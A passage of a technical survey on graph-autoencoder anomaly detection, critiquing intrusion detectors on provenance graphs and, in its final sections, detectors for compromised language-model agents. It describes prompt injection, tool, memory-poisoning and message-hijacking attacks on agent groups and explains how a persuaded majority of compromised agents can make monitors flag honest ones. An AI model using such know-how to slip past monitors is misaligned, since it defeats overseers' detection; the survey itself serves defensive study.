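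This is awkward for graph autoencoders, whose main claimed advantage is that they use a node's surroundings. But the claim for Velox rests on the best of five runs, and choosing the best run requires labelled attacks. Reporting the best run also favours unstable systems. If two detectors both average 0.60 and their results are normally distributed, the best of five runs will average 0.66 for a detector with a standard deviation of 0.05 and 0.89 for one with a standard deviation of 0.25. An engineer who deploys a detector gets one run and can't tell from it whether the detector is stable.

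*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later re-ran six detectors on the same benchmark. MAGIC and NodLink each raised more than 90,000 false alarms on E3-THEIA, compared with 456 for MAGIC in its original evaluation. Stricter labels explain only part of the increase. MAGIC originally flagged about 25,800 nodes in total, so even if all of them were benign, more than 64,000 false alarms must come from other differences, such as the features, the data split or the threshold.

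The ProvFusion team also compared the node scores of MAGIC and Orthrus and found no malicious node that scored high with both. Requiring both detectors to agree, which is meant to reduce false alarms, would therefore have missed every malicious node. ProvFusion uses voting to combine scores for a node's attributes, surroundings and events. On six DARPA datasets, it averaged 24.8 true positives and 6.2 false positives, while the next best method averaged 7.2 and 136.5. Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated that result yet.

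### Anomalies made for the benchmark

Many benchmark graphs contain no known anomalies, so researchers plant some. A common method for planting structural anomalies is to pick a group of nodes, often 15, and connect them all to one another. In the Cora citation network, the average paper has four edges, and this method adds 14, so counting edges is enough to find most of the planted nodes. DOMINANT's structure error tends to be larger for nodes with many edges, so a high AUROC may partly reflect the number of edges rather than what the model learned about normal structure.

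Planted feature anomalies have a less obvious flaw. The usual recipe picks a node, draws perhaps 50 others at random, and gives the node the features of whichever is furthest away. In Cora, the features record which words a paper contains, so

squared distance = words in A + words in B − 2 · (words in both)

If a paper has 18 words and shares none with two candidates of 10 and 30 words, its squared distances to them are 28 and 48. The recipe therefore favours the longer document, so a detector could do well by counting words.

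DOMINANT's results in the contamination tests partly fit this concern. It did much better on Cora, which had planted anomalies, than on Books, Disney, Enron and Reddit, where the anomalies came from the original data. But it did best on Weibo, whose anomalies weren't planted either.

Other benchmarks take a dataset with two classes and treat one as anomalous, as Kim and colleagues did with molecules and proteins. One way to check whether a detector measures unfamiliarity or just some property such as size is to swap the classes, which reversed GLADC's ranking. Another is to score every graph by its number of nodes or edges. If that alone gives an AUROC of 0.95, then 0.98 from a graph autoencoder is only a small improvement.

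Provenance benchmarks contain recorded attacks, but Bilot and Pasquier cite work that found that the benign activity in the DARPA data is partly synthetic and the attacks are too conspicuous. Both flaws make detection easier than it would be in an office, and may help explain why Velox did so well with text alone.

*PIDSMAKER* points out that these datasets also have no separate label for benign anomalies, such as software updates and maintenance. A published false-positive rate therefore can't show whether a detector raises false alarms on everyday work or only on rare events, which attackers can use as cover. On one OpTC host, the attacker delivered a backdoor through an update to the text editor Notepad++. OCR-APT's anomaly detector missed the malicious program, and its recall on that host was 0.77, its lowest on any of the six DARPA hosts.

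## Testing and strengthening a detector against an adversary

The attackers in DARPA's 2018 and 2019 exercises could not have designed their attacks to evade MAGIC or KAIROS, which did not exist until years later. Results on recordings of those exercises therefore apply to attackers who ignore the detector. An adaptive adversary, who chooses inputs knowing how the detector works, may evade it much more often, and measuring the difference requires a test against such an adversary.

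### What a test has to state

A claim such as "recall fell by only 5% under attack" means little without the test conditions. The next table lists these conditions, with examples for the browser detector.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Possible changes | The adversary can add events through processes it controls, but can't delete logged events |
| Knowledge | The adversary knows the model's design and training data, but not its threshold |
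| Malicious actions that must remain | A process reads the password file and sends data to an outside address |
| Limit on the changes | At most 1,000 added events |
| Result | The share of attacks detected at 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 added events |

The third condition keeps the test valid, because a modified graph in which nobody reads the password file may raise no alarm but no longer contains an attack.

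The last condition calls for a curve, because a single number depends on the limit that the tester happened to choose. For each attack i, let bᵢ be the smallest number of added events that stops every alarm about it, with bᵢ = 0 if the detector misses the unmodified attack. Then

detection at limit b = share of attacks with bᵢ > b

Suppose four attacks need 20, 400, 3,000 and more than 5,000 added events to evade the detector. The detection rate is 100% with no added events, 75% when the attacker can add up to 100, 50% at 1,000 and 25% at 5,000. A tester who added only 10 events would still detect all four attacks and would report that the detector is perfectly robust.

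This curve can never rise, because an adversary allowed to add 1,000 events can choose to add only 10. If a measured curve rises, the search for harmful changes missed some. Even a measured curve that falls is only an upper limit on the true curve, since a better search could find smaller changes that work.

The threshold has to stay at the value set on benign validation data, and the results should include false alarms on the modified graphs. A control test with random extra activity also helps. If random activity does as much damage as carefully chosen activity, the detector will probably also fail on a busy day without an adversary.

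### Replayed inputs and adaptive tests

The easiest robustness test is to run the new detector on graphs modified to deceive another detector. This checks for one known weakness. If the other detector averages over a whole graph and the new one scores single edges, the new one may pass simply because it has no average to dilute, and its own weaknesses would remain untested.

An adaptive test searches for changes that lower the scores of the detector being tested, including any defence added to it. Targeting the detector itself can greatly affect the results. In the image experiments described earlier, an undefended autoencoder did much better against images altered to deceive a different model than against images altered to deceive the autoencoder itself.

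Adaptive tests can also mislead, because a weak search for attacks makes any detector look strong. One way to check the search is to remove the limit on how much the attacker can change. The detection rate should then fall close to zero unless something in the detector's design prevents it, and the tester should be able to identify what that is.

### ProvFusion with added edges

ProvFusion, the voting detector from the previous section, makes a good worked case because Yang and colleagues published its results for several amounts of change. It gives each node three scores:

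- **Attribute.** Word2vec turns the node's file path, command line or network address into a vector. The score is the average distance to the nearest benign vectors, so it doesn't depend on the node's edges.
- **Structure.** A masked graph autoencoder receives only the types of nodes and events. The score is the distance between the node's embedding and the nearest benign embeddings.
- **Causal.** A second masked autoencoder also receives the text vectors. A small network then predicts the types of event on each edge from the embeddings at its two ends, and the node's score is the largest error on any of its edges.

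ProvFusion converts each score to a percentile of the benign validation scores and feeds the percentiles to seven simple detectors. Three use one score each, two combine the two highest scores, and two combine all three. Each detector's threshold is the highest value that any benign validation node reached on it. ProvFusion raises an alarm for any node that gets at least four votes. In one DARPA attack on an Android phone, the compromised Firefox process had percentiles of 1.0 for attributes, 0.3 for structure and 1.0 for the causal score, and got five votes.

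Yang and colleagues tested robustness with the attack from the 2023 mimicry study, which adds benign-looking edges around malicious nodes. They don't name the dataset in their results table, but the numbers fit E3-CADETS, which has 68 malicious nodes. The first row below comes from the main results on that dataset, and the precision values are calculated from the counts.

| Added edges | Malicious nodes found | False alarms | Precision | MCC | ADP |
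|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 9 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 23 | 31 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 22 | 34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Yang and colleagues write that the attack caused no missed detections, but the table shows two at 5,000 edges. These matter less than the 34 false alarms, which alone would have lowered the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to 0.38 even if ProvFusion had still found all 24 nodes. The attack detection precision (ADP) of 1.00 is more encouraging, because each attack still had a node ranked above the benign ones. An analyst who works down the ranked list would therefore find every attack quickly, but would spend more than half the effort on false alarms if they checked the alarms in random order.

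ProvFusion was tested with an attack that the mimicry study designed for detectors that score whole graphs. Nobody adapted it by searching for edges that would lower ProvFusion's three scores. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of attack doesn't suit a detector like theirs and leave adaptive attacks to future work. The results also suggest that the attack followed a fixed procedure. ADP fell to 0.92 with 1,000 added edges and then recovered with 3,000, which could not happen if each row showed the worst case.

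The test also reveals little about the voting, because detection on E3-CADETS depends entirely on the causal score. The causal score alone finds the same number of malicious nodes as the full system, 24, with the same single false alarm. Without it, ProvFusion finds none there, and only 1 instead of 91 on E3-THEIA. The seven votes are also far from independent, since they come from only three scores. An adaptive test would have to measure how far an attacker can shift each score and how many votes change as a result.

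It would also help to publish how far each attack lies from the threshold before any changes. In the one DARPA attack that ProvFusion missed, one node had percentiles of 0.983, 0.984 and 0.988 and still didn't get enough votes. Some of the attacks it caught may have cleared the threshold by just as little, but a count of detections can't show that.

### Scoring nodes instead of whole graphs

ProvFusion's results are what one would expect from scoring each node by the edge with the highest error. If a malicious process has three edges with errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 2.6, and then gains 20 ordinary edges with errors of 0.3, its score stays at 2.6.

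| Score for the process | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean edge error | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| Largest edge error | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The added edges lower the mean error but leave the maximum unchanged. They also give every benign node they touch another chance of a large error, which probably explains why false alarms rose so much more than missed detections. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result from the Velox benchmark, where mimicry aimed at whole graphs had little effect on most detectors that score nodes or edges.

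Scoring nodes therefore removes the whole-graph dilution described earlier. Detection is also easier because an attack usually involves several nodes, and an analyst may need only one correct alarm to start investigating.

But the errors in the table stayed fixed, and in a graph autoencoder they wouldn't, because new neighbours change a node's embedding and every prediction based on it. The dilution formula then applies again on a smaller scale. Suppose the encoder takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours, and a malicious process and its four neighbours all lie 10 from the ordinary value. With a ordinary neighbours added, the process's embedding lies at a distance of

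10 · 5 / (5 + a)

which is 10 with none added, 5 with five and 2 with twenty. The size of the rest of the graph has disappeared from the formula, but the size of the neighbourhood has taken its place. This is the worse position in one respect, because a process has far more influence over its own edges than over the activity of the whole computer.

A designer can limit the effect by making part of the score independent of a node's neighbours. MAGIC's embedding includes the node's own starting vector, which new edges cannot change, but this vector encodes only the node's type. ProvFusion's attribute score depends on the node's own text. Both still need the neighbourhood to detect attacks in which each node looks ordinary by itself.

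### R-CAID: links to root causes

Goyal, Wang and Bates, in *R-CAID* (2024), trace the problem to what they call the curse of locality. A node embedding covers only a few hops, while an intrusion may have started much further back. In their example, a DARPA attack began when Firefox visited a compromised website and ended inside sshd, the program that handles remote logins. It is very odd for sshd to descend from a web page, but an ordinary two-layer embedding of sshd would contain no trace of the page.

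R-CAID adds that information directly:

1. It looks for root causes, which are files and network connections whose first recorded event passes information to something else.
2. It makes a copy of each root cause, with the same features, and draws an edge from the copy to every node that descends from the original, however distant.
3. It computes node embeddings from both the ordinary neighbours and these copies. No edges lead into the copies, so later activity can't change their features.
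4. It clusters the benign process embeddings and scores a new process by its distance from the nearest cluster.

The network learns by predicting each process's program name, so it isn't an autoencoder. But the score is an embedding distance, and the root links would work just as well with an autoencoder's encoder.

The defence relies on the order of events. An intruder who already controls a process can make it read ordinary files, but can't go back and change how the intrusion began. This assumes the log is complete and nobody has tampered with it.

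Goyal and colleagues tested R-CAID against an adversary who knew the model, the training data and the test data, and who could add any edge, whether or not a real program could produce it. The next table compares R-CAID's AUROC with that of the same network without root links.

| Dataset | R-CAID | R-CAID, attacked | No root links | No root links, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theia | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.897 | 0.820 |
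| Trace | 0.990 | 0.660 | 0.645 | 0.541 |
| StreamSpot | 0.672 | 0.619 | 0.614 | 0.469 |

The paper's abstract reports the result on Theia, which is the most favorable to R-CAID. On Trace, R-CAID lost 0.33, about three times as much as the network without root links. Even so, R-CAID under attack did about as well on Trace as the other network did without an attack. The StreamSpot row is unreliable because another passage of the paper gives 0.619 and 0.469 as the results *without* an attack.

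The small drop on Theia also understates the attack's practical effect. Before the attack, R-CAID could find every malicious process with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. After it, finding them all meant a rate of 10%. With 10,000 benign processes, false alarms would rise from 20 to 1,000.

This is the strongest adversary in any of the three provenance tests, but its search was limited. R-CAID clusters embeddings, so it has no loss that an adversary could directly increase. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier on labelled nodes and looked for edges that would mislead it. The search also chose edges one at a time, and each took up to two hours to find, so the attacked graphs contain few changes. On Trace, the share of malicious processes found without any false alarms rose under attack, from 34% to 56%. An adversary who targeted R-CAID's own score could have avoided this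 increase by leaving the graph unchanged.

The labels may also favour R-CAID. Goyal and colleagues labelled every node that descends from an attack's entry point as malicious. R-CAID's extra edges connect nodes to the entry points they descend from, so the model receives almost the same information that defines the labels. These edges might help less if the labels covered only the intruder's own actions.

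Several weaknesses remain:

- A root cause can't help if it looks ordinary, as it would when a thief logs in with a stolen password.
- The encoder combines a node's root causes with attention weights. If those weights add up to 1, a process with many harmless root causes could dilute the suspicious one. The test kept the root links fixed, so it didn't measure this.
- To save memory, R-CAID drops root causes that reach more than a chosen share of the graph. With the strictest setting, 5%, a root cause in Theia would have to reach about 186,000 nodes, while the average one in the attacks reached 4,156. Goyal and colleagues consider it unlikely that an intruder could exploit this without being noticed. A defender could also simply exempt outside network addresses from the rule.

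### MirGuard: training on altered graphs

MirGuard changes the training rather than the graph. Sang and colleagues make altered copies of each benign graph and train the encoder to give the copies similar embeddings. Graph changes that don't affect what the system is doing should then have little effect on the anomaly score.

The copies have to follow system logic. A process may gain an edge to a file, a network connection or another process, but two files can't gain an edge between them, because files don't act on each other. Other changes add or remove nodes, or swap the features of two nodes of the same type. The swap seems to do nothing, since MirGuard's only node feature is the type.

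The training loss compares embeddings by their cosine similarity, sim:

loss = −ln [ e^(sim(copy 1, copy 2)/T) / Σ e^(sim(copy 1, other)/T) ]

Here T is a constant, and the sum covers the second copy and some unrelated graphs. With T = 0.5 and two unrelated graphs at a similarity of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.85 to 0.34 as the similarity between the two copies rises from 0.3 to 0.9. Training therefore pulls copies of the same graph together and pushes different graphs apart. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest cluster of benign embeddings, divided by the average of that distance in training.

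Sang and colleagues tested MirGuard and three older detectors with several kinds of change. The table gives the AUROC when malicious nodes gain edges to benign ones. The results without changes match those for E3-CADETS.

| Share of the graph changed | ThreaTrace | MAGIC | FLASH | MirGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.954 | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.996 |
| 20% | 0.854 | 0.862 | 0.889 | 0.984 |
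| 50% | 0.756 | 0.745 | 0.828 | 0.972 |

The older detectors all score nodes, so the table also supports the point that an attacker can influence node scoring through the neighbourhood. In MAGIC's own test on another dataset, however, adding edges didn't lower its AUROC, which shows that an attack's effect depends heavily on the amount and kind of change.

MirGuard does best by a wide margin, but some of the figures for its rivals can't be correct. At 50%, Sang and colleagues give MAGIC a precision of 0.334 and an F1 of 0.533. With that precision, F1 can't exceed 0.501 even if the detector finds every malicious node. Several other pairs of figures for the older detectors have the same problem.

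The amounts of change tested are also hard to relate to a real intrusion. E3-CADETS has about 3.3 million edges in this version, so even the smallest test would add about 330,000 if the percentage refers to edges. Sang and colleagues note that such large changes are difficult to make without leaving traces. ProvFusion's test stopped at 5,000 edges, about 0.1% of its graph, so the two sets of results cover different amounts of change. Another of MirGuard's tests gives malicious nodes the features of benign ones. If the only feature is a type, this may turn a process into a file, and the attack would no longer work.

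None of the attacks adapts to MirGuard. They also resemble the changes it trains on, which alter half of the nodes or edges, as the largest attack does. We should expect a detector to do well on changes like those it trained on.

Sang and colleagues tested whether this kind of training matters by replacing it with a masked autoencoder. Under a combined attack at 20%, F1 was 0.84 with the replacement, compared with 0.96 for MirGuard. They did not compare logical changes with purely random ones, so they did not measure how much respecting system logic helps.

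#### Stability needs distance as well

There is a more basic difficulty with training for stability. Suppose that each added edge moves a node's embedding by at most L, that the node starts at distance d from the benign embeddings, and that the threshold is τ. To stop the alarm, an adversary needs at least

(d − τ) / L

added edges. With d = 10, τ = 1 and L = 0.5, this is 18. If training halves L and nothing else changes, the number doubles to 36. But training that makes the encoder less sensitive may also bring malicious nodes closer to benign ones. If d falls to 5, the number drops to 16, which is worse than before. If τ halves too, it is 18 again, and the training has gained nothing.

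MirGuard trains only on benign graphs, so it has no examples from which to learn the difference between an intrusion and the changes an intruder makes to disguise it. An encoder that learns to ignore changes to half of a graph may well learn to ignore a small attack too. MirGuard's high AUROC on unmodified E3-CADETS data suggests that this didn't happen there, but those tests use the lenient ThreaTrace labels described earlier.

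The loss also compares whole graphs, while the DARPA tests score individual nodes. A graph's embedding can stay nearly the same while a few of its node embeddings change a lot. A loss that compared the same node in both copies would target the DARPA task more directly.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs altered to make it fail. Huang, Pei and colleagues (2021), in *On Generalization of Graph Autoencoders with Adversarial Training*, adapted it to Kipf and Welling's autoencoder. Each training step first looks for a small change to the features or the edge weights that raises the reconstruction loss. It then minimizes

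reconstruction loss + 4 · KL(embeddings after the change ‖ embeddings before it)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. Like MirGuard's loss, the second term rewards embeddings that stay put, but the changes are the most harmful ones the step can find, not random ones.

Huang and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary data, not resistance to an adversary. The AUROC for predicting missing links rose from 0.906 to 0.930 on Cora and from 0.880 to 0.925 on CiteSeer, but hardly changed on PubMed. They report that anomaly detection also improved in tests on BlogCatalog, ACM and Flickr, with reconstruction error as the anomaly score. These gains don't show that the detector would resist deliberate changes.

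The training also covers the wrong kind of change for intrusion detection, because it strengthens or weakens existing edges but never adds new ones. Adding events is the main change an intruder can make. Huang and colleagues left added and deleted edges to future work.

Four years later, Sang and colleagues took a different approach with MirGuard. They argue that adversarial training suits provenance graphs poorly because malicious examples are scarce and the training may not help against unfamiliar attacks. Scarcity isn't a problem for the method of Huang and colleagues, which alters benign data instead, and MirGuard's own training may also fail to help against unfamiliar attacks. Adversarial training that adds edges under MirGuard's logical rules would test whether the encoder learns more from the worst changes than from random ones.

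### Certificates

An adaptive test can show that a detector fails, but it can't prove that the detector will never fail. A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the result for a given input. It therefore gives a lower bound on robustness, whereas a test gives an upper bound.

ProvFusion, R-CAID and MirGuard have no certificates. Most certificates for graph networks cover classifiers. They guarantee, for example, that a paper in a citation network keeps its predicted subject if an adversary changes at most a few links. An anomaly detector instead needs a guarantee that a malicious node's score stays above the threshold.

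For a score based on the nearest benign embedding, it is easy to prove that moving an embedding by a distance m brings it closer to the nearest benign embedding by at most m. It is harder to prove an upper limit on m that holds for a trained network with several layers and any combination of added edges. That limit would play the role of L in the formula above.

A simple average shows what such a proof can offer. Suppose a graph of n nodes has an embedding at distance D from the benign centre. An adversary adds a nodes, each at most R from the centre, and the existing node embeddings don't change. The new distance is then at least

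(n · D − a · R) / (n + a)

With n = 500, D = 2, R = 10 and a threshold of 1, the detector is certain to still raise the alarm after an attacker adds 45 nodes. This guarantee is nearly useless, because a computer can create 45 new files and processes in moments.

Another method, randomized smoothing, works with any detector because it doesn't depend on what happens inside. The defender makes thousands of copies of the graph, deletes edges from each at random, and raises an alarm if the detector flags a large enough share of them. Suppose each edge disappears with probability 0.9. All b added edges then disappear from a copy with probability 0.9^b, which leaves a random copy of the original graph. Therefore

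share flagged after the change ≥ 0.9^b · share flagged before it

If the detector flagged 99% of the copies before the change, and the alarm requires 5% to be flagged, the alarm is certain to survive 28 added edges. But the detector has to recognize the attack with nine-tenths of the edges missing, so the guarantee is weakest for small attacks, which are the easiest to hide. If only five edges reveal an attack, all five are missing from 59% of the copies. At most 41% of the copies can then be flagged for the right reason, which reduces the guarantee to 19 edges.

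The limit in a certificate also has to match what an intruder can do. A guarantee against 28 added edges doesn't cover an intruder who adds 29. It doesn't prevent a flood of false alarms either, since it concerns only alarms that should persist, and it doesn't help with an attack that the detector misses from the start.

ProvFusion's one exact guarantee is that adding edges can't change its attribute score, because that score doesn't use edges. But the detector that uses only this score found no malicious nodes on three of the six main datasets, including E3-CADETS.

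## Using the method on groups of language-model agents

Several language models can work on one task as agents that send each other messages. Each agent has its own role and memory, and sometimes tools, such as a program that reads email. If an attacker plants false instructions in one agent, the others may accept its answers and repeat them. Researchers have tried to find compromised agents with graph anomaly detection methods, including DOMINANT, the autoencoder with one decoder for edges and one for features.

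### From a conversation to a graph

Each agent becomes a node, and the adjacency matrix has a 1 wherever one agent receives another's messages. The node features come from the agents' text. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) passes each agent's reply through SentenceBERT, a language model that turns passages into fixed-length vectors that are similar when the passages have similar meanings. In every round, each agent reads the question and its neighbours' replies and writes a new reply, so the features change from round to round, while the edges usually stay the same.

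In a provenance graph, an attack often creates new edges, for example when a browser opens a password file. Among agents, a false answer travels along the same edge as a correct one. An autoencoder that reconstructs only edges therefore has almost nothing to detect, and detection depends on how well the text embeddings separate false answers from correct ones. That can be difficult, since "the total is 41" and "the total is 42" probably have nearly identical embeddings.

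The graphs are also tiny. The usual test has eight agents, three of them compromised, while a provenance graph may have hundreds of thousands of nodes. Each agent makes up 12.5% of any average, so averaging dilutes an anomaly much less. But the compromised agents can shift the baseline against which each agent is compared. Suppose the detector measures each agent's distance from the group's average embedding, and honest agents are at 0 while compromised ones are at 10. The second row of the table gives the distances after the attackers persuade two honest agents to repeat their answer.

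| Agents at 10 | Group average | Distance of an agent at 0 | Distance of an agent at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 5 of 8 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 3.75 |

Once most agents in a group give the same false answer, the honest agents become the anomalies. Miao and colleagues measured how false answers spread in an undefended group of 50 agents, some of which had false records in their memories. The attack success rate rose from 5.7% after one round of messages to 20.9% after three. A detector therefore has to work before the attackers' view becomes the majority view.

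### How three detectors score agents

BlindGuard detects anomalous agents by comparing their embeddings. It has no decoder or reconstruction error, so it is not an autoencoder. For each agent, a small neural network combines the agent's own text embedding, the average of its neighbours' embeddings and the average of the whole group's into one vector. Miao and colleagues train the network on benign conversations by adding random noise to some agents' text embeddings and teaching it to place the altered agents away from the unaltered ones. An agent's anomaly score is high when its vector has low average similarity to the other agents' vectors. Training requires no recorded attacks, but random noise in a vector of several hundred numbers has little in common with a fluent false argument.

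The bi-level detector of December 2025, XG-Guard, is not an autoencoder either. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, embed each reply as a whole and also each of its tokens (words or parts of words), because a malicious instruction may take up only a few words of a long reply. A graph network adds information from the neighbours. At both levels, the score is the agent's distance from the average of the conversation. Training teaches the network to match agents with the average of their own conversation and not with that of another. XG-Guard then combines the two scores, after standardising them:

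score = s_reply + Cov(s_reply, s_token) · s_token

If the two levels tend to rank agents in opposite orders, the covariance is negative and reverses the token score. Replacing this step with a plain average of the two scores lowered the AUROC for one type of attack from 0.99 to 0.47. But XG-Guard still compares agents with a group average, so a persuaded majority could mislead it as in the table above.

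*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a graph autoencoder. It is designed to inspect messages before the agents act on them. It embeds each agent's role, memory, tools and history, attaches the embedding of the incoming message, and runs a two-layer graph network to estimate how the message would spread. A decoder trained on benign conversations then reconstructs the resulting agent states. The anomaly scores are the reconstruction errors of the individual agents and of the pooled group.

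However, SAIGuard's decoder rebuilds the graph network's output, not its input. If the graph network drops the detail that makes a message malicious, that detail will not add to the reconstruction error.

SAIGuard raises an alarm when any of its errors exceeds

median + 3 · 1.4826 · MAD

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the benign errors from their own median. For benign errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the threshold is about 7.4. It stays there if the 5 becomes 100, so one strange benign conversation can't loosen it the way the operating system upgrade loosened the thresholds in the earlier example. But Shi and colleagues compute the errors on the training conversations, which the decoder has already learned to rebuild. New benign conversations will probably exceed the threshold more often.

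### DOMINANT as a baseline

Pan and colleagues compared XG-Guard with DOMINANT and BlindGuard under three kinds of attack. In prompt injection, the attacker alters the instructions of the compromised agents. In tool attacks, compromised tools lead agents to, for example, steal private data. In memory attacks, the attacker inserts false records of earlier conversations. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini in four layouts: a chain, a tree, a star and a random graph.

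The table averages the published results over the four layouts. Attack success is the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly after three rounds.

| Attack (dataset) | AUROC, DOMINANT | AUROC, BlindGuard | AUROC, XG-Guard | Attack success, no defence | With DOMINANT | With XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (CSQA, common sense) | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 40% | 32% | 23% |
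| Prompt (MMLU, exam questions) | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 37% | 25% | 21% |
| Prompt (GSM8K, school maths) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Tool (InjecAgent) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 41% | 13% | 7% |
| Memory (PoisonRAG) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 22% | 15% | 4% |
| Memory (CSQA) | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 25% | 45% | 2% |

DOMINANT did well only against tool attacks, perhaps because a reply about stealing personal details uses very different words from an ordinary answer. On the CSQA memory attacks it did worse than chance, and the group would have been better off without it.

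The reason is that every defence in this test flags the three highest-scoring agents and cuts their connections. The published AUROC values fit the formula 0.2 + (4/15) · k almost exactly, where k is the average number of compromised agents among the three flagged, so Pan and colleagues seem to have computed AUROC from whether each agent was flagged, not from the full ranking. An AUROC of 0.30 then means that DOMINANT caught an average of about 0.4 of the three compromised agents per conversation, while random choice would catch 1.1. It mostly disconnected honest agents and left the remaining honest ones in a group where more than half of the members were compromised.

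The low score may be because agents with the same false memory give similar answers, while honest agents differ in their wording. An autoencoder could then reconstruct the compromised agents better than the honest ones, much as in the reconstruction flip. None of these studies tested this explanation. When Miao and colleagues ran DOMINANT on the same kind of attack, its average AUROC was also below chance, at 0.38, but attack success was about 25% with or without DOMINANT.

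Better detection doesn't always help the group. On GSM8K, XG-Guard found nearly all of the compromised agents and DOMINANT found far fewer, yet attack success was about 10% with both. Some of that 10% is probably ordinary mistakes, which the measure also counts.

Flagging exactly three agents also makes the test easier, because the defender knows how many are compromised. In a conversation without an attack, the same rule would cut off three uncompromised agents out of eight. These AUROC figures therefore don't measure how many false alarms a detector with a real threshold would raise.

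### The comparison with SAIGuard

Shi and colleagues also used eight agents, three attack instances and GPT-4o-mini. They added communication hijacking, in which an attacker changes a message as it passes between two honest agents. The table shows attack success averaged over the same four layouts.

| Attack | No defence | DOMINANT | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 17.9% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
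| Tool attack | 54.1% | 52.3% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Memory poisoning | 51.2% | 48.8% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Communication hijacking | 14.0% | 3.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 30.7% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

DOMINANT helped substantially only against hijacking. Its result on tool attacks contradicts the earlier study, in which it cut attack success from 41% to 13% on the same dataset. XG-Guard's results on PoisonRAG differ even more, at 4% in its own evaluation and 39% here. Different definitions of success may explain part of these differences. Shi and colleagues seem to count a whole conversation as lost if an honest agent carries out the attacker's tool call, while Pan and colleagues count the share of agents. Either way, the two studies' numbers can't be compared directly.

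SAIGuard also has both better detection and a better remedy. The other defences disconnect an agent after it has replied. SAIGuard replaces a malicious prompt with a benign one, or asks an honest sender to write its message again, so the group keeps all eight agents. This probably contributes to its task accuracy, which averaged 89.8%, compared with 68.0% for DOMINANT and 63.8% without a defence. Pairing DOMINANT with the same remedy would show how much of the gap comes from the anomaly scores.

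The graph may add little to detection. Without the simulated spread of messages, SAIGuard's F1 for detecting malicious messages on PoisonRAG fell only from 98.7% to about 96%. Shi and colleagues justify the simulation with a six-agent example in which no agent's state moved by more than 3% but the state of the whole group moved by 52%. If the group's state is a sum or average of the agents' states, this can happen only if those states nearly cancel out, which would be odd for embeddings of agents working on the same task.

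### MAADBench: errors without an attacker

Agents also make errors on their own. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark built from such errors. The agents solve puzzles in a simulated escape room. One agent picks the real clue from several fakes, another solves the maths or coding problem in it, and a third adds the answer to the reading of an instrument, such as a thermometer. In the hardest rooms, a planner also chooses the order of the puzzles. A program generates each room together with its correct answers, so it can label every action as right or wrong without human judges.

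Ma and colleagues ran 200 rooms with five language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and collected 5,200 traces for about $394. They evaluated 25 detection methods on 17,180 actions, of which about 20% were wrong. The methods fall into four groups by what they learn from: unlabelled data, normal actions only (the group that includes graph autoencoders), a small set of labelled errors (5%), or full labels.

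The next table shows some of the results. DeepSAD, XGBoost and the one-class SVM are general-purpose methods that use text embeddings, token counts and response times. G-Safeguard is a graph network for agents, trained on labelled examples. Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, reads the trace and judges it. The last column gives the average AUROC over seven types of action, such as choosing a clue or calculating the final reading.

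| Detector | Learns from | AUROC, all actions | AUROC, within action types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | No examples | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DOMINANT | Normal actions | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| One-class SVM | Normal actions | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| BlindGuard | Normal actions | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Six examples in the prompt | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| DeepSAD | 5% labelled errors | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| G-Safeguard | Full labels | 0.83 | 0.71 |
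| XGBoost | Full labels | 0.88 | 0.78 |

DOMINANT has the best overall AUROC (0.70) of any method that learns without labelled errors, but within a single type of action it is slightly worse than chance on average. This can happen because some actions fail much more often than others. About 43% of the final calculations were wrong, but only 0.5% of the checks on whether a puzzle was solved. Suppose two types of action are equally common, and one fails 40% of the time while the other never fails. A detector that gives every action of the first type the same high score and every action of the second the same low score has an AUROC of 0.81, although it can't tell a wrong calculation from a right one. DOMINANT's overall score probably reflects this kind of sorting by action type.

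The way Ma and colleagues built the graph may partly explain the poor result. Each node holds an agent's instructions, which are the same whether the agent is right or wrong, and the edges hold the replies. Standard DOMINANT doesn't reconstruct text attached to edges.

DOMINANT's alarms were also mostly false. Ma and colleagues flagged as many actions as there were errors in the test data, which makes precision, recall and F1 equal. DOMINANT's F1 was 0.27, so about a quarter of its alarms were correct, compared with about a fifth if actions were flagged at random. XGBoost's F1 was 0.59. An engineer couldn't set the threshold this way, because they wouldn't know the true number of errors.

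BlindGuard's poor result may come from a mismatch with the task. It flags an agent that differs from the rest, which makes sense when all the agents answer the same question. In the escape room, the agents have different jobs, so they should differ.

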